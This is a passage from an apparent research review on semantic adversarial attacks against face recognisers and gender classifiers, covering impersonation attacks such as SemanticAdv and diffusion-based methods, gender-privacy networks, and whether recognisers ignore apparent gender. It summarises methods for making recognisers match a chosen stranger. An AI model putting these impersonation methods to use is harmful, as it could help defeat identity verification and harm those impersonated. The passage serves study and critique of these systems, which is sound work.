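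A Type I attack and a gender-privacy tool can both lead a face recogniser to report the same person and a gender classifier to report a different gender. Only human judgements of the pictures can distinguish the two. If people see a woman in an altered photograph of a man, the recogniser has missed a visible change, but if they still see the man, the gender classifier is wrong. Kim and colleagues' success rates on Amazon's service can't be used to tell which happened, because no people judged the pictures.

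### Misleading a gender classifier

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) edited traits such as glasses, age and nose shape until a gender classifier changed its output. It used two existing kinds of generator, Fader Networks and AttGAN, which take a photograph x and a list of trait settings a, and return an edited photograph G(x, a). A Fader Network's encoder learns to leave the chosen trait out of the latent code, so the decoder has to take it from a. The attack adjusts only the few settings in a, using the gradient of the classifier's loss passed back through the generator, and repeats until the label flips.

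The printed loss is max(0, s_other − s_original), where s_original is the classifier's score for the original gender and s_other is its score for the other one. The two scores are in the wrong order, because the loss is already zero for a correctly classified photograph and gives the search no gradient. Minimising it would keep the classifier's answer the same, which is what a Type I attack needs. With the scores swapped, the loss reaches zero when the answer changes.

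The classifier was 99.7% accurate on ordinary CelebA photographs. Joshi and colleagues attacked it using 500 of these photographs and compared their search with a simpler method that tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst.

| Edited traits | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after ten random tries |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
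| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Glasses, age and smile together | 3% | 87% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin together | 1% | 81% |
| Glasses, age and nose shape, with three generators in a row | 18% | 55.6% |
| Five traits with AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six traits with AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Editing several traits in one Fader Network worked best. But the chain of three generators did slightly worse than nose shape alone, even though the attacker could have left the glasses and age settings unchanged. With five AttGAN traits, ten random guesses easily beat the optimisation. So some of these differences reflect how well the search worked, not only how the classifier responds to each trait.

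Joshi and colleagues also studied the effect of the number of traits in a simplified setting. They proved an upper bound on a linear classifier's error that grows with the number of directions in which the attacker can change the image, regardless of the number of pixels. In an experiment with 10-by-10-pixel images, accuracy fell as they allowed the attacker more directions. This helps explain why an attacker who controls one trait has less power than one who controls every pixel.

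The attack succeeds only if people still see the original gender, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't measure that. Both AttGAN sets include a moustache. If the edit gave a woman a convincing moustache and viewers took her for a man, the classifier would be right to change its answer. Subtler edits raise the same problem because, as Hou and colleagues found, CelebA traits overlap in latent space, so a setting for nose shape may also alter features that people use to judge gender.

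Some of the failed attempts come closer to the Type I attack. Joshi and colleagues show severely distorted faces that the classifier still labelled correctly, and conclude that such networks tolerate large changes to visible traits. These pictures would be invariance-based examples if viewers had also seen the person's gender as different.

### Matching a chosen stranger

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) edited one person's photograph so that a face recogniser matched it to another person of their choice. Each edit visibly changed one of 17 traits, mostly hair colours and expressions, which they selected because changing them should leave a person recognisable.

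The method starts by editing the trait with StarGAN, an image-editing network. It then mixes the original and edited versions inside the network, at an inner layer where each picture is a large block of numbers called a feature map:

f* = β · f_original + (1 − β) · f_edited

Each entry of the feature map has its own weight β between 0 and 1. The search adjusts these weights to bring the decoded picture's embedding closer to the chosen stranger's until the distance reaches the match threshold. A second term in the loss keeps neighbouring weights similar so that the result looks smooth.

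The attack needed the separate weights. When Qiu and colleagues used a single number to control the strength of the whole edit, the attack on their main recogniser succeeded for one of the 1,280 faces they tested (0.08%). With a weight for every entry, it succeeded for all of them at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and for 99.45% at 1 in 10,000. A face counted as a success if any of its 17 edited versions matched. At the stricter rate, some individual edits, such as opening the mouth slightly or arching the eyebrows, worked less than half the time.

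An ordinary change of hair colour or expression almost never made a face match the chosen stranger, which is how a good recogniser should behave. The attack's success came mostly from the fine adjustments to the mixture, and the visible edit mainly helped those adjustments look natural. Qiu and colleagues' single-number version is the kind of baseline that the FaceNet experiment lacks.

The pictures also worked on commercial systems that the search had never used. Qiu and colleagues generated them against their own recogniser with an unusually strict threshold, then submitted them to two online services:

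| Service | SemanticAdv, 1 in 1,000 | SemanticAdv, 1 in 10,000 | Best pixel-noise attack, 1 in 1,000 | Best pixel-noise attack, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 67.69% | 48.21% | 56.12% | 33.67% |
| AliYun | 36.50% | 19.50% | 30.00% | 18.00% |

Qiu and colleagues had 77 people compare images for quality. Participants chose the SemanticAdv pictures as reasonable-looking in 39% of trials, against 30% for a standard pixel-noise attack. A rate of 50% would be close to random guessing. Participants judged only whether a picture looked reasonable, so the result doesn't establish that they still recognised the original person, which is the condition that makes the match a mistake.

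### Separating style from class

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, also used a variational autoencoder. Tang and colleagues trained the SVAE's encoder to make the label easy to predict from z, but the later method trains the encoder to make it hard. A classifier learns to predict the label from z, while the encoder learns to push that classifier towards equal probabilities for every class. A further penalty encourages the latent numbers to vary independently, so that each controls one visible feature.

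The resulting code should describe style, such as the thickness of a pen stroke, and not the class. But the separation can't be complete, because the decoder has only z to work from and must still draw a 7 and not a 1. Changing a "style" number may therefore also change what the picture shows.

For digits, the code has 20 numbers. Wang and colleagues selected 11 as meaningful, including those for thickness, rotation and the bend of the horizontal stroke. For faces, the code has 256 grids of 64 by 64 numbers, and four of the grids control lighting, smile, beard and age. The attack makes small random changes to one feature, then widens the range until enough of the changes alter the target network's answer. It needs only the network's label for each picture, not its gradients.

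Wang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with 99.1% accuracy and a face classifier that identified celebrities with 81.3% accuracy. They counted an attack on an image as successful if at least a tenth of the sampled changes fooled the classifier. Editing one chosen feature succeeded for more than 80% of images, and allowing any single feature to be edited raised this to as much as 100%. Undirected changes to the latent code never succeeded. Wang and colleagues don't say whether these figures describe digits or faces.

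The edited faces differed much more from the originals than the edited digits did. On a structural similarity scale where 100 means identical, the best version of the method averaged 84 for digits but only 32 for faces. The default minimum for a satisfactory example was 52, so a typical edited face would fail unless the limit was relaxed for faces. Even for digits, a similarity score doesn't show which digit people would see. In one example, the classifier reads a 7 as a 1 after a change in thickness. If people also read it as a 1, the classifier has made no error.

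### Diffusion models and text prompts

Later attacks use diffusion models, which produce more realistic images. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods. One adjusts an image's latent code and the model itself, and the other mixes in parts of another image's code. The paper reports success rates of about 100% in several settings.

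Some newer methods need no starting photograph. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes InSUR, a method that generates pictures from a written description and steers the process so that classifiers mislabel them. It deals with objects and animals, not faces. For example, a picture generated from the word "canoe" should look like a canoe to people, but a classifier should label it as something else.

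Hu and colleagues check that an attacked picture still fits its description by generating a second version without the attack. They count a success only if the classifier labels the unattacked version correctly and the attacked one wrongly, and they also measure how similar the two pictures are. This check is stronger than a success rate alone, but it can miss small differences that change a picture's meaning.

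Among the pictures with correctly labelled twins, an average of 62.0% to 75.8% fooled the classifiers, depending on which network guided the generation. When Hu and colleagues excluded near misses, such as mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark, the rates were 47.9% to 57.4%. They also asked models that answer questions about images which of four types of vehicle a picture showed. The attack succeeded in 22% of cases on LLaVA-1.5 and 35% on Qwen2.5-VL.

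The latest diffusion attacks on faces continue the impersonation work. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) adapts a diffusion model to each pair of faces, using a text description of the target person. It limits most of the change to the face and leaves the background alone. In a companion study, *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), the model redraws the whole image to avoid visible seams around the face.

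Both studies used 1,000 source faces and five target faces from each of two photograph collections. The attacker had no access to the recogniser under test and optimised against three others. At a nominal false match rate of 1%, the average success rate was 85.90% for Adv-TGD and 84.86% for DiffAttack. Both attacks were least successful against FaceNet, at about 63%.

However, the success rates for Adv-TGD and DiffAttack aren't independent measurements. Multiplying each of Adv-TGD's eight rates by 0.98785 and rounding gives DiffAttack's rates exactly. With 1,000 pairs per collection, each rate should also be a multiple of 0.1%, but DiffAttack's include 87.72% and 62.63%. Averaging over several runs could explain the extra decimals, but not the constant ratio.

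The threshold is doubtful too. Unedited source photographs already matched their targets 4.31% of the time on average, and 13.6% of the time in one test, well above the nominal 1%. With only five target faces, one or two that match unusually many people could have raised these figures. The researchers also took their thresholds from earlier attack studies, and Parlayıcı and colleagues found that copied thresholds often admit more strangers than intended.

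It is also unclear whom viewers would recognize in the edited pictures. Ahmadieh and Karimian say that Adv-TGD's search gradually refines the jawline, eye shape and skin texture to match the target. If this makes the picture look like the target, a match is partly justified. Both studies report that the edited pictures stay structurally close to the source photographs, with scores of 0.981 and 0.961 out of 1. But these scores cover the whole image, and small differences in shape can change a face's identity.

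The DiffAttack study notes that earlier impersonation methods often fail when the source and target differ in gender, but it gives no separate results for same-gender and cross-gender pairs. Such results would help show how much recognisers rely on gender.

### Hiding gender but keeping identity

Gender-privacy tools are the methods most similar to the Type I attack. A company may collect a face photograph only to recognise a customer, but software can also infer the customer's gender from it. In *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017), Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues built a network that alters the photograph to prevent this inference while keeping it usable for recognition. The method is "semi-adversarial" because the altered photograph is meant to mislead a gender classifier but still work with a face-recognition network.

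The system uses an autoencoder to redraw the photograph, a gender classifier to classify the result, and a face matcher to compare it with the original. The main training updates only the autoencoder, using feedback from the other two parts. Afterwards, the autoencoder runs without them.

The autoencoder takes a greyscale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and an average face of the same gender as the person photographed. Mirjalili and colleagues made the average faces from 65,160 photographs of men and 92,190 of women. The last layer combines the redrawn photograph with an average face of the same gender, the opposite gender or a blend of the two. Choosing the opposite gender produces the privacy version.

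Training uses three losses. X is the original, X′_same and X′_opp are the versions made with the same-gender and opposite-gender averages, y is the person's recorded gender, and S is the cross-entropy between a target and a prediction.

- **Pixel loss:** Σ S(X, X′_same), summed over all pixels. This teaches the autoencoder to reproduce the photograph, in a first stage of training.
- **Gender loss:** S(y, f_G(X′_same)) + S(1 − y, f_G(X′_opp)), where f_G is the gender classifier. It rewards the correct gender for the same-gender version and the wrong one for the opposite-gender version.
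- **Matching loss:** ‖R(X′_same) − R(X)‖², where R is the matcher's embedding. It keeps the redrawn face close to the original in the embedding.

After the first stage, the gender and matching losses, weighted equally, replace the pixel loss. Without the first half of the gender loss, which may seem unnecessary for privacy, the autoencoder learned changes that worked only on the classifier used in training.

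The matching loss applies only to the same-gender version. It helps preserve the privacy version's identity score only indirectly, because the same network produces both versions. The Type I attack instead applies the identity term directly to the picture whose gender it changes.

Mirjalili and colleagues tested the privacy version on software not used in training: a commercial gender classifier, a research classifier called IntraFace, and a commercial face matcher. The true match rate is the share of genuine pairs that the matcher accepts, measured here at a false match rate of 1%.

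| Photographs | Errors by commercial gender classifier | Errors by IntraFace | True match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCT | 5.1% → 25.4% | 8.0% → 39.2% | 99.88% → 98.44% |
| LFW | 2.8% → 18.8% | 33.4% → 72.5% | 90.29% → 83.45% |
| AR-face | 9.3% → 26.9% | 16.9% → 53.8% | 94.97% → 90.81% |

Matching still worked fairly well, although on MUCT the share of genuine pairs rejected rose thirteenfold, from 0.12% to 1.56%. Privacy protection was weaker, as the commercial classifier still gave the correct gender for roughly three quarters or more of the altered photographs.

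Mirjalili and colleagues wanted the altered face to look similar to the original, but they didn't test this with human viewers. The omission matters because the last layer adds an average face of the opposite gender. If that made a man look like a woman while the matcher still accepted him, the privacy tool would have produced a Type I example.

### Classifiers the tool has never met

*FlowSAN* (2019), by Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, aims to fool gender classifiers that it wasn't trained against. It runs several semi-adversarial networks in sequence, and each learns to mislead a different gender classifier, starting from the previous network's pictures. The researchers made these classifiers differ by training them on different versions of the data, with photographs from an under-represented racial group repeated. For every network, a matching loss compares the output with the original photograph's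 embedding, so that small changes to identity don't build up unnoticed. This loss also applies to the opposite-gender version, unlike the one in the 2017 design.

They tested the result on four sets of photographs, with six gender classifiers and four face matchers not used in training. The equal error rate in the table is a classifier's error rate at the setting where it mistakes men for women as often as women for men. For privacy, the ideal is 50%, the same as guessing. The matching figures use a stricter false match rate than before, 0.1%.

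| Version | Gender equal error rate | True match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 10% | 76.3% |
| Average of three separately trained networks | 23% | 64.9% |
| Three networks in sequence (FlowSAN) | 49% | 61.9% |
| Five networks in sequence (FlowSAN) | 64% | 35.4% |

Three networks in sequence brought the gender classifiers close to random guessing. Adding two more worsened both matching and privacy. Privacy suffered because a classifier was then wrong 64% of the time, so anyone who reversed its answers would be right 64% of the time. Mirjalili and colleagues describe matching as retained, but the three-network version lost almost a fifth of the genuine matches achieved with the original photographs.

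The six classifiers were trained on ordinary photographs, and the experiment doesn't test one trained on altered photographs. Someone who expected the tool to be used could run it on photographs of known gender and train a new classifier on the altered versions. If the alterations leave a consistent trace, that classifier might recover the gender even though all six failed.

The same group's PrivacyNet (2020), which Ahmadieh and Karimian cite, extends semi-adversarial networks to several attributes at once. Many of the newer tools in their comparisons hide identity instead of gender. They add make-up or other subtle changes to a photograph so that people still recognise the person but automatic systems match it to someone else. The aim is the same as in an impersonation attack, but the user is the person in the photograph. In the Adv-TGD comparison, the make-up method DiffAIM had an average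 success rate of 82.85%, about three points below Adv-TGD.

Another approach removes gender from the embedding and leaves the photograph unchanged. Mirjalili and colleagues mention one such method, SensitiveNets (2019), but object that people cannot read a database holding only embeddings, and that the database becomes incompatible when its owner changes the face matcher. The approach also makes part of the Type I failure intentional, since a recogniser whose embedding contained no gender information could not reject a face because its gender had changed.

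## Do face recognisers overlook apparent gender without an attack, and is that a mistake?

FaceNet's false matches came from a search that used FaceNet's own scores. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), psychologists at the University of Stirling, tried a similar change of gender without any search. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, they altered faces to look like another gender or race and submitted them to six commercial recognisers: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, FaceSoft, FaceX, Kairos and Microsoft. They ran the tests in July and August 2019 and identify the systems only by number to avoid ranking the products.

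### A gender change with no search behind it

The faces belonged to 170 men and 132 women in the Glasgow Unfamiliar Face database, which has photographs of each person from two different cameras. PsychoMorph, a program for altering faces in perception research, describes a face by its colours and the positions of 179 marked points. Hancock and colleagues averaged many photographs of white actors, did the same for white actresses, and added the difference between the averages to each face. If x is a man's face, m the average man and w the average woman, the altered face is

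x′ = x + 1.2(w − m)

With a factor of 1 instead of 1.2, x′ would differ from the average woman exactly as x differs from the average man, so it would keep everything particular to the man in x. The extra 20% makes the new gender clearer.

Each recogniser compared the altered face with a second, unaltered photograph of the same person, using the threshold its maker recommends. The FaceNet experiment compared each altered face only with the photograph it was made from, which makes a match easier. The Stirling pictures also can't contain a hidden pattern fitted to a recogniser, because no recogniser's output guided the alteration.

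| Alteration | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 | System 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 98.8% | 42.9% | 99.4% |
| Woman to man | 99.2% | 88.6% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 30.3% | 97% |
| White man to Black man | 76.4% | 19.4% | 55.8% | 31.1% | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| White woman to Black woman | 43.9% | 6.1% | 44.7% | 11.3% | 0% | 18.3% |

Five of the six systems matched nearly 90% or more of the gender-altered faces. System 5 matched far fewer, but it also rejected between a fifth and two thirds of genuine pairs on ordinary tests. The study doesn't give match rates for the Glasgow photographs before alteration, so we can't tell how many of system 5's rejections were related to gender.

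These figures roughly provide the baseline that the FaceNet experiment lacks. Kairos also labels gender, and Hancock and colleagues used it to check their alterations. It labelled 129 of the 170 altered men female (some of the other 41 had beards). It labelled all 132 altered women male, though it had labelled 8 of them male before the change. System 1 matched every man and all but one of the women. So for at least 252 of the 302 faces, or 83%, Kairos's gender label changed and system 1 still reported the same person. The FaceNet attack succeeded in 69.8% of attempts. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the recognisers and thresholds differ, and people rather than software judged gender in the FaceNet experiment. But they suggest that against some recognisers an attacker could drop the identity term and just change the gender.

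Changing race had a larger effect on all six systems. The figures for women are hard to interpret, though, because Kairos labelled 105 of the 132 women male after the change of race. Either the alteration also made them look more masculine, or Kairos was wrong. The second explanation is plausible, since *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy*, by Gbekevi, Achu and colleagues, describes an audit in which the gender classifiers of Amazon and Kairos each mislabelled at least 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

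### Would people have rejected these pairs?

Hancock and colleagues write that people would reject such matches "out of hand", but they didn't show the altered pairs to anyone. They rely on earlier research, including an experiment in which Campanella and colleagues blended male and female faces in equal steps. Observers judged two neighbouring faces more different when one looked male and the other female. This is good evidence that apparent gender affects judgements of identity, but it doesn't establish how many of the 302 faces people would have taken for someone else.

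The study's human data come from four ordinary matching tests that were designed to be difficult and had 700 pairs in total. One used photographs of male models from different shoots, and another used two Dutch television presenters who look alike. Depending on the test, people correctly accepted 68% to 78% of the pairs showing the same person and correctly rejected 64% to 80% of the pairs showing different people. System 1 made six errors across all 700 pairs.

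Across the six systems, those that accepted more genuine pairs in the ordinary tests also matched more of the altered faces. A loose threshold could produce this pattern, because it accepts more pairs of every kind. Systems 3 and 6, which matched nearly all the faces with altered gender, also wrongly matched about 40 and 25 of the 260 ordinary pairs that showed different people. But system 1 wrongly matched only four, so a loose threshold can't explain its results. Hancock and colleagues suggest that a network that is very good at ignoring lighting, pose and age also ignores some changes that people care about.

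People and recognisers agreed to some extent about which ordinary pairs were hard, and they agreed more on pairs showing the same person than on pairs of different people. The rank correlation between a system's scores and human accuracy averaged 0.41 for same-person pairs and 0.27 for different-person pairs. Between the scores of two recognisers, it averaged 0.72 and 0.57 respectively.

### Gender edits made with GANs

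Another experiment at first seems to contradict the Stirling result. Banerjee, Aggarwal and Ross (2022), in *Can GAN-induced Attribute Manipulations Impact Face Recognition?*, edited 2,641 CelebA photographs of 853 people with two GANs, AttGAN and STGAN. They changed thirteen traits, including gender, one at a time and tested the edited photographs on the recognisers ArcFace and VGGFace. The table gives the share of genuine pairs that each recogniser rejected at a false match rate of 1%. The last column comes from a smaller test on 495 LFW photographs.

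| Edit | STGAN, VGGFace | STGAN, ArcFace | AttGAN, VGGFace | AttGAN, ArcFace | AttGAN, ArcFace, on LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 25% | 32% | 25% | 17% |
| Gender | 42% | 30% | 43% | 47% | 26% |
| Eyeglasses | 39% | 31% | 52% | 98% | 99% |
| Fringe | 28% | 23% | 35% | 57% | 86% |
| Moustache | 28% | 20% | 34% | 45% | 36% |
| Pale skin | 27% | 18% | 34% | 40% | 33% |

Banerjee and colleagues rank gender as the second most damaging edit after eyeglasses, but this holds for only two of the four combinations of editing model and recogniser on CelebA. With STGAN and VGGFace, gender did the most damage, and with AttGAN and ArcFace, a fringe did more damage than gender. On LFW, gender was the least damaging of the thirteen edits for both recognisers.

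The 22-point rise with AttGAN and ArcFace may have little to do with gender, because AttGAN's redrawing of the photographs seems enough to explain it. ArcFace rejected 49% of genuine pairs when both pictures were redrawn without an edit, and 46% when one was redrawn and the other gender-edited. With another combination of image editor and recogniser, the gender edit did raise the rejection rate, by up to 12 points more than redrawing alone did. The eyeglasses result also looks like an artefact, because AttGAN drew glasses badly and could only fade existing ones, not remove them.

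Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the absolute figures. ArcFace rejected 17% of unedited genuine pairs on LFW and VGGFace rejected 39%, which is very poor on a test where FaceNet had reached 99.63% accuracy seven years earlier. The images may have been prepared incorrectly. The comparisons also appear to include pairs of an edited picture and its own source photograph. These are easy matches, which would help explain why some edits seem to improve recognition.

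Even if we accept the figures, the recognisers still matched 53% to 70% of the gender-edited CelebA pairs. The edits were cruder than PsychoMorph's, mostly adding make-up to men and facial hair to women, and nobody checked whether viewers saw a different gender.

### Strangers of different genders rarely match

Face recognisers do not ignore gender completely, since they falsely match a man and a woman less often than two men or two women. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) made 195 billion comparisons between immigration photographs of different people from 24 countries, and reports each algorithm's false match rates for same-sex and different-sex pairs.

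An algorithm labelled imperial_002 falsely matched people born in one of the countries with strangers of the same sex about once in 13,000 comparisons and with strangers of the other sex about once in 309,000, a ratio of 24. The ratio ranged from 18 to 43 across the 19 countries where the rates were high enough to calculate it. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), an annex that charts each algorithm, gives similar results for others. The ratios for two versions of 3divi range from 12 to 37 and from 19 to 55.

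*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) compared 333 volunteers using five commercial face recognisers and one iris recogniser. All five face recognisers, but not the iris recogniser, gave higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers who shared a gender and race.

To measure how much gender and race contributed to the scores, Howard and colleagues arranged the average score for every pair of volunteers in a table and used principal components analysis to split its variation into independent patterns. They calculated how strongly each pattern grouped people by gender and race, then weighted the results by how much of the variation each pattern explained. Grouping by gender and race together accounted for an average of 10% of the variation, ranging from 6% to 14% across recognisers, so gender alone must account for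 less. When they rebuilt the scores without the patterns that grouped people, it became harder to tell pairs of images of the same person from pairs of strangers, so those features were giving the recognisers some help.

### Faces that gender classifiers get wrong

An unedited photograph of a woman that software labels male offers a natural test. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021; not the SemanticAdv group) used police photographs of 26,401 people, divided into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared photographs of different people within each group, so both people in a pair always had the same recorded gender and race.

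When a gender classifier mislabelled one of the two photographs, the pair usually scored slightly lower than average. With ArcFace and Microsoft's classifier, the drop was between 0.002 and 0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1. When it mislabelled both, the score rose by 0.012 to 0.049. These changes would be expected if recognisers and gender classifiers respond to some of the same features. Two women whom software labels male may resemble each other in those features more than they resemble other women.

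Qiu and colleagues expected pairs with one mislabelled photograph to produce fewer false matches. Gbekevi and colleagues counted the false matches on the same data and found fewer for both groups of women, but the rate for Black men rose slightly, from about 0.04% to 0.05%. With both photographs mislabelled, the rate for Black men was as high as 0.54%. There were too few mislabelled white men to say much about them. A lower average score doesn't guarantee fewer false matches, because those come from the few highest scores.

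For each person whose gender was mislabelled, Gbekevi and colleagues also found the most similar other man and the most similar other woman. White women labelled male had an average similarity score of 0.772 with the closest white man and 0.765 with the closest white woman. This difference may not mean that the recogniser also treated them as men, because the database held more than three times as many photographs of white men as of white women, and the best score from a larger pool tends to be higher. White men labelled female averaged 0.767 with men and 0.686 with women, and none matched a woman at the threshold of 0.755. The larger pool of men exaggerates that gap too.

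Qiu and colleagues also found that pairs of photographs of the same person scored lower for people with at least one mislabelled photograph than for other people. The gap was clearest for men. The cause could be a real change in appearance, such as longer hair, or a poorly exposed photograph that would confuse both kinds of software.

### Why a recogniser can do both

A recogniser can respond to gender when it compares strangers and still match a person whose apparent gender has changed. A rough calculation from NIST's figures shows how, assuming that scores for same-sex and different-sex strangers follow bell curves with the same spread. The false match rate of 1 in 13,000 for same-sex strangers puts the threshold 3.78 standard deviations above their average score. The rate of 1 in 309,000 for different-sex strangers puts the same threshold 4.51 standard deviations above their average. The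 two averages are therefore only about 0.73 standard deviations apart.

Such a gap would explain about 12% of the variation in strangers' scores if the two kinds of pair were equally common. This is close to the 10% that Howard and colleagues measured for gender and race together, although their method and data were different. A small difference in the average score has a large effect on the number of false matches because false matches lie far out in the tail of the score distribution.

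Two photographs of one person usually score well above the threshold, so a drop of 0.73 standard deviations need not bring them below it. PsychoMorph adds little more than the average difference between men and women, so it may lower the pair's score by about that much and leave the rest of the resemblance intact. If so, apparent gender counts as modest evidence about identity, which strong resemblance elsewhere can outweigh. With a stricter threshold, a smaller drop is enough to make the pair fail, which fits the collapse in Kim and colleagues' success rates at Amazon's strict setting.

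Standard tests don't measure whether face recognisers overlook apparent gender. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's current summary of how error rates vary between groups, measures false matches only between people of the same sex, age group and region. NIST reasons that a real impostor would borrow a document from somebody similar. This makes the test harder in the way that matters for detecting stolen passports, but a recogniser could pass it without responding to gender.

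### Is "same gender" part of "same person"?

A face recogniser should still match people whose apparent gender has changed. Some people transition, and others wear make-up or dress in ways that change how strangers read their gender, but they are still the same people and keep their passports and bank accounts. Tang and colleagues are therefore wrong to call being the same gender "a necessary condition of the same person". Their condition would make every match between a man's photograph and a convincing female version of it an error.

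An earlier preprint by Hancock and colleagues says that transgender people "are indeed the same person" and cites work by Kumar and others on recognising people before and after transition. The published paper drops this passage and says instead that the study has no implications for transgender people, because nobody knows whether PsychoMorph's changes resemble those from hormones or surgery. That caution is reasonable, because the study's high match rates don't show that recognisers work well across transition, where years may also separate the photographs.

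The evidence on make-up is better. One of the four ordinary matching tests used pictures of women from online make-up videos, some with heavy make-up and some without. Four of the six recognisers accepted at least 98.6% of the genuine pairs and the other two accepted about 80%, while people accepted 74%. The test doesn't involve a change of apparent gender, but it shows why developers want networks that can match pictures of the same person despite changes in styling.

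A recogniser could enforce Tang's condition by rejecting any pair to which a gender classifier gives different labels. Hancock and colleagues mention such a rule and leave the question of whether it is desirable to public debate. With Microsoft's classifier, the most accurate of the three that Gbekevi and colleagues tested, 7.2% of random pairs of Black women contained exactly one mislabelled photograph, compared with 0.2% of pairs of white men. The share among genuine pairs should be lower, because a classifier often makes the same mistake about the same person twice. Still, the rule would turn away Black women far more often than white men, and it could also turn away people who had transitioned.

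In return, the rule would prevent few ordinary false matches. If strangers of different sexes match 18 to 43 times less often than strangers of the same sex, mixed-sex pairs account for about 2% to 5% of all false matches between random people. The rule would do more against a deliberate gender change, at least until attackers learned to mislead the gender classifier as well.

Gender labels can also be wrong. Gbekevi and colleagues note that when someone chooses to present as another gender, they may prefer the label counted as a "misclassification".

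### What should count as the right answer?

Without Tang's condition, researchers need another way to decide when a match is wrong. They could ask who the image depicts, whether observers see the same person in both images, or whether a generated face depicts anybody at all. The attack's success rate depends heavily on which criterion they use.

| What decides | FaceNet attack | Stirling gender change, system 1 |
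|---|---|---|
| Tang's condition: a new apparent gender means a new person | 69.8% | at least 83%, with Kairos judging gender |
| Who the image depicts | 0%, if an edited portrait still depicts its subject | 0%, on the same assumption |
| Whether observers see one person | not measured; at most FaceNet's match rate | not measured; at most 99.7% |
| Whether the face depicts anybody | at least 69.8%, if nobody is depicted | 99.7%, if nobody is depicted |

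One possible standard is **who the image depicts**, which for an ordinary photograph means whoever stood in front of the camera. Recognisers are trained on labels that record who each photograph shows, and testers such as NIST count errors by the same standard. It also protects people whose appearance changes, because their identity doesn't depend on how they look to a stranger. Hancock and colleagues lean this way when they describe the altered picture as the same underlying face, so that a match is surprising but "not necessarily wrong". If that is right, system 1 made one mistake on the 302 gender-altered faces, when it failed to recognise one of the women.

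It is hard to say when an edited portrait stops depicting its subject. PsychoMorph keeps the individual features and shifts them all by the same average amount, so there is a good case that the result still shows the same man. The SVAE search redraws the face from a latent vector that may have moved a long way, and only FaceNet's own score limits the change. Starting from his photograph is not enough to make the result a portrait of him, since the same photograph could be edited into a picture of a terrier.

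A match can be judged by **whether observers see one person**. This criterion is closest to the idea of an oracle, and it suits cases where people will act on the picture. When a dating app puts a verification badge on a profile, as in Sarda's test, other users take it to mean they would recognise the account holder from the photographs. If they wouldn't, the match has misled them, whatever the history of the image file.

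The FaceNet experiment didn't measure whether people saw the same person in each pair, because its annotators judged only gender. If they had also judged that a quarter of the successful pairs could show the same person, the success rate would have fallen from 69.8% to about 52%. The rate could also have risen if some pictures that failed to change gender convincingly looked like a different man.

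Any such test needs a control, because people are bad at matching strangers. In the four ordinary tests, people judged 22% to 32% of genuine pairs to be two different people, while system 1 accepted almost all of them. An "attack" that replaced one real photograph of a person with another would therefore appear to succeed about a quarter of the time. People might make fewer errors on the edited faces, which share their pose and lighting with the originals, but nobody has measured this. The answer also depends on who is looking, since a man's sister might recognise him in a picture that thirty strangers took for an unknown woman.

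One can argue that a face generated by the SVAE depicts nobody, because no one sat for the picture, and that FaceNet is therefore wrong to match it to any real person. The argument is strongest for systems that issue credentials. A passport office needs a photograph of the applicant and cannot accept a generated face, even one that looks exactly like the applicant. On this view, the change of gender is irrelevant, and FaceNet's error rate is the share of generated faces that it matched, which is at least 69.8%.

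But a recogniser only compares two images, and checking whether a camera or a decoder produced them is a job for other software. If every match with a generated face counted as an error, so would a match with the autoencoder's faithful, slightly blurred copy of the original photograph. It seems better to judge the recogniser by what the picture shows, and to treat the acceptance of a generated picture as a failure of the whole system.

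In the StyleGAN version of the attack, both pictures in each pair are synthetic, so there is no real person whose identity could show whether FaceNet was wrong to match them. The only way to judge is by whether people see one person or two.

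## Why do trained networks ignore changes that people see?

An image classifier reduces each picture to far fewer numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers, which the network turns into 1,000 class scores. Many different pictures must therefore share the same scores. That is harmless if they differ only in lighting or position, or if most of them are meaningless noise. But some networks also give the same scores to clear pictures of different things. In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues trace this largely to how classifiers are trained.

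### Pre-images

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. If F(x) is the list of class scores that a network gives to an image x, the pre-image of those scores is

{x* : F(x*) = F(x)}

This is a level set by another name. An inner layer's activations and the final label have pre-images too.

A pre-image grows wherever a network discards information. One common operation, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so later layers receive the same value for −1 and −5. Subsampling keeps some values and drops their neighbours. Because an ordinary network loses information at many layers, it is hard to work out afterwards what was lost. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier that discards nothing until its last step.

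### Recombining two images

Jacobsen and colleagues' classifier, a fully invertible RevNet, converts an image into a code with as many numbers as the image itself. Every step has an exact inverse, so each code corresponds to exactly one image. The classifier uses only a small part of the code, one number per class, as its class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues call this part z_s and the remainder z_n. For an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, z_n contains more than 99% of the numbers.

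This makes an attack possible without any search:

1. Encode image A and keep its decision part, z_s.
2. Encode image B and keep its remainder, z_n.
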